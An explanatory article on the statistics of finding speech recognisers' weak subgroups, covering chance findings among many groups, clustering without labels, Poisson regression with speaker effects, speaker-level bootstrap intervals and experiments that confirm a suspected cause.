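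A search for weak groups can only find weaknesses that its labels describe. Koudounas and Giobergia (2024), in *Houston we have a Divergence*, searched recordings from the Apollo missions, using labels for the speaker, noise level, speaking rate and length. Whisper's medium English model had an error rate of 80.0% overall, 83.0% in the worst group and 76.7% in the best. The labels therefore explained little of the difficulty, nearly all of which was common to every group. The worst group had a high signal-to-noise ratio, although less noise generally went with fewer errors. Training the model further on Apollo speech lowered the overall rate by 20 points, to 60.0%, compared with a gap of 6.3 points between the best and worst groups.

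### How many groups look weak by chance

Koudounas and colleagues count a gap as significant if t exceeds 2. A single comparison will pass that test by chance about 4.6% of the time, so about 110 of the 2,414 groups would pass even if the recogniser were equally good on all of them. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, would require a t of about 4.3, and the worst LibriSpeech group, with a t of 4.16, would narrowly fail. That correction is probably too strict because many of the groups share utterances, but a t of 4.16 is still much weaker evidence among 2,414 comparisons than it would be in a single one.

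The difference between women and men is even less certain. A gap of 11.24 points with a t of 4.16 implies a standard error of 2.7 points. If the men's group has a similar standard error, the 7.4-point difference between the two groups has a t of about 1.9. This calculation also treats every utterance as independent, although the roughly 80 to 90 utterances in the women's group come from at most 20 readers. The researchers describe the result as a disparate impact of gender, but a few women whose speech is hard to transcribe could have produced it.

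The worst of many groups also tends to look worse than it is, because groups can rank low partly by chance. One remedy is to find weak groups in one set of recordings and measure them on another. Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2025) do this in *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Speech Models*, using separate validation and test sets. For LibriSpeech, these sets share no speakers. They also remove near-duplicate groups. For example, if young women have an accuracy gap of −0.39 and young women with long utterances have a gap of −0.41, they keep only the first group, because utterance length barely changes the gap.

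### When labels are missing

In the subgroup search, LibriSpeech's only demographic label was gender. Some datasets have more. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026) describes one from the loudspeaker manufacturer Sonos with gender, age and dialect labels for 170,000 voice commands, and one from Meta that also covers ethnicity and socio-economic background. Both consist of commands a few seconds long, so they can't show whose speech is hard to transcribe in a meeting. Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Leveraging confidence models for identifying challenging data subgroups in speech models* that companies may also be unable to collect such labels from customers for privacy reasons.

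Without labels, an analyst can turn each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers from a neural network that places similar recordings close together. A clustering program then groups neighbours, and the analyst looks for clusters with many errors. This can reveal a weakness that nobody thought to label, but the analyst must listen to the recordings to find out what they have in common. A cluster may contain only one person's voice, or a mixture of recordings with no obvious theme.

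The 2025 study compared the two approaches by using each to choose extra training data. On a set of spoken commands, where the model had to identify the request, accuracy started at 91.6%. Adding data from the two weakest labelled groups raised it to 96.6%, adding random data raised it to 92.6%, and adding data chosen by clustering the model's own embeddings lowered it to 89.8%. The comparison favoured the labels, however, because they included parts of the answer, such as the action and object in the command, and a developer of a transcription system has no equivalent label.

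A cluster is useful for diagnosis only if its members also have similar errors. *SURE-Tagger* (2026) groups recordings by descriptive tags, without looking at the errors, and then measures

η² = 1 − (squared deviations from each cluster's mean error) / (squared deviations from the overall mean error)

A value of 1 means that all recordings within each cluster have the same error rate. Splitting 1,000 recordings into six random groups would give about 0.005 on average.

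Results from very small clusters can still be misleading. In one cluster, 21 recordings with very short references raised the median character error rate to 100%, whereas the pooled rate, which also included 17 Thai recordings, was 17.26%. The researchers recommend reporting such clusters with their sizes or leaving them out of the headline averages.

People can also check clusters as a program builds them. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had a program propose errors that might belong together and select examples for an annotator to check. In tests on toxic-comment classifiers, this method achieved competitive accuracy for several groups with 2% to 10% of the available labels. Annotation would be slower for speech because the annotator has to listen to each example.

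### Several factors in one regression

If most of the noisy recordings in a test set also contain echo, comparing noisy with quiet recordings mixes the two effects. Regression estimates both at once. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, use a Poisson regression, which is designed for counts. For each utterance,

ln(expected errors) = ln(words) + group effect + speaker effect + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

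The x values describe the utterance, for example 1 for noise and 0 for quiet, and fitting the model gives the θ values. Because the equation uses logarithms, each factor multiplies the error rate. A θ of 0.1 means about 11% more errors, since exp(0.1) ≈ 1.11.

The speaker effect is a random effect, which means the model assumes that each person's effect comes from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's width. The more speakers vary, the wider the interval for a group with few speakers.

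The next invented example shows when regression can separate two factors.

| | Quiet | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| No echo | 5% | 10% |
| Echo | 8% | 16% |

Noise doubles the error rate and echo multiplies it by 1.6, whether or not the other is present. If the test set contained only recordings with neither factor (5% error) and recordings with both (16%), the analyst would know only that noise and echo together multiply errors by 3.2. Noise alone might account for the whole increase. No regression can separate the two effects without some recordings that have only one factor.

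The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. In the example, noise adds 5 percentage points and echo adds 3, but together they add 11. The earlier subtraction formula would therefore give an interaction of 3 points, while the regression would give none.

Liu and colleagues tested their regression method on simulated data in which two groups had the same underlying error rate, so a correct method should find a significant difference only about 5% of the time. In one simulation, a factor that raised errors by 11% was present in 90% of one group's utterances and 10% of the other's. A plain comparison found a significant difference 83.3% of the time, and the regression did so 5.1% of the time. In another, each group had 5,000 utterances from 100 speakers who differed considerably. The plain comparison found a significant difference 42.6% of the time, and the regression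 did so 5.2% of the time.

They then compared men and women in LibriSpeech. The table gives the men's error rate divided by the women's, with 95% intervals.

| Test set | Ignoring speakers | With speaker effect | With speaker effect and wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (40 speakers) | 0.86 (0.76–0.97) | 0.88 (0.67–1.14) | 1.01 (0.76–1.33) |
| Other (33 speakers) | 1.34 (1.23–1.46) | 1.28 (0.93–1.76) | 1.19 (0.87–1.64) |

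In an analysis that ignores differences between speakers, men are significantly easier to recognise than women in one half of the test data and significantly harder in the other. Once the regression accounts for speakers, neither difference is significant. Koudounas and colleagues found their group of fast-speaking women in the same clean set. Liu and colleagues' results don't refute that finding, because they used a different recogniser and looked at all women, but their intervals show how little 40 readers can reveal about gender.

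To adjust for wording, the researchers added numerical summaries of each sentence's vocabulary. The gap on the clean set disappeared, which suggests that the men may have read easier sentences. But LibriSpeech's speakers read from different books, so wording and speaker are partly confounded here as well.

The regression leaves out utterances with an empty reference, so it can't count words that a recogniser inserts during silence. An unlabelled factor can also distort the estimates for labelled factors correlated with it.

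### An interval for a group's error rate

The bootstrap is a simpler way to show how uncertain a group's error rate is. It imitates repeating the study with new people:

1. From the group's n speakers, draw n at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Pool all their errors and words and compute the word error rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. The rest form a 95% interval.

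Suppose a group has eight speakers with 200 words each, and the recogniser makes 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 30 and 80 errors on them. The pooled error rate is 200 / 1,600 = 12.5%. Resampling speakers gives an interval of about 7% to 21%, which is wide mainly because the resampled rate depends on how often the last speaker is drawn. Treating all 1,600 words as independent would give about 11% to 14%, which is far too narrow. Without the last speaker the rate is 8.6%, so the analyst should listen to that person's recordings before concluding that the whole group is hard to transcribe. With so few speakers, even the wider interval is approximate and often too narrow.

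To compare two recognisers, the analyst should use the same speakers for both in each draw and compute the difference each time. Researchers often skip this step when they publish intervals. *VoiceCodeBench* reports an interval of 90.3% to 93.1% for the share of items that OpenAI's leading system recovered, but acknowledges that its method does not account for the clustering of items by speaker and recording.

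### Confirming a suspected cause

Even a large gap with a narrow interval shows only an association between a group's features and its errors. For instance, short, fast utterances in audiobooks may often be lines of dialogue, and the errors could come from their exclamations and unusual names. A developer who collected more fast speech might then see no improvement.

New recordings can show whether the weakness is real. The developer would define the group in advance, including the cut-off for "fast", and record people who were not in the first test. To test the effect of gender, the developer would have men and women read the same sentences at similar speeds.

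Altering the original recordings can help to find the cause. If speed is the problem, slowing the fast clips should remove many of the errors. Because slowing also changes the sound, the developer should slow some clips of normal speed too and compare the results:

effect of speed ≈ (WER of fast clips − WER of fast clips slowed) − (WER of normal clips − WER of normal clips slowed)

Suppose slowing the clips lowers the error rate on the fast ones from 17% to 10% and raises it on the normal ones from 6% to 7%. The estimate is 7 − (−1) = 8 points. If neither rate changes, speed is probably not the main cause. The developer could then test length by cutting longer recordings by the same readers into short pieces.
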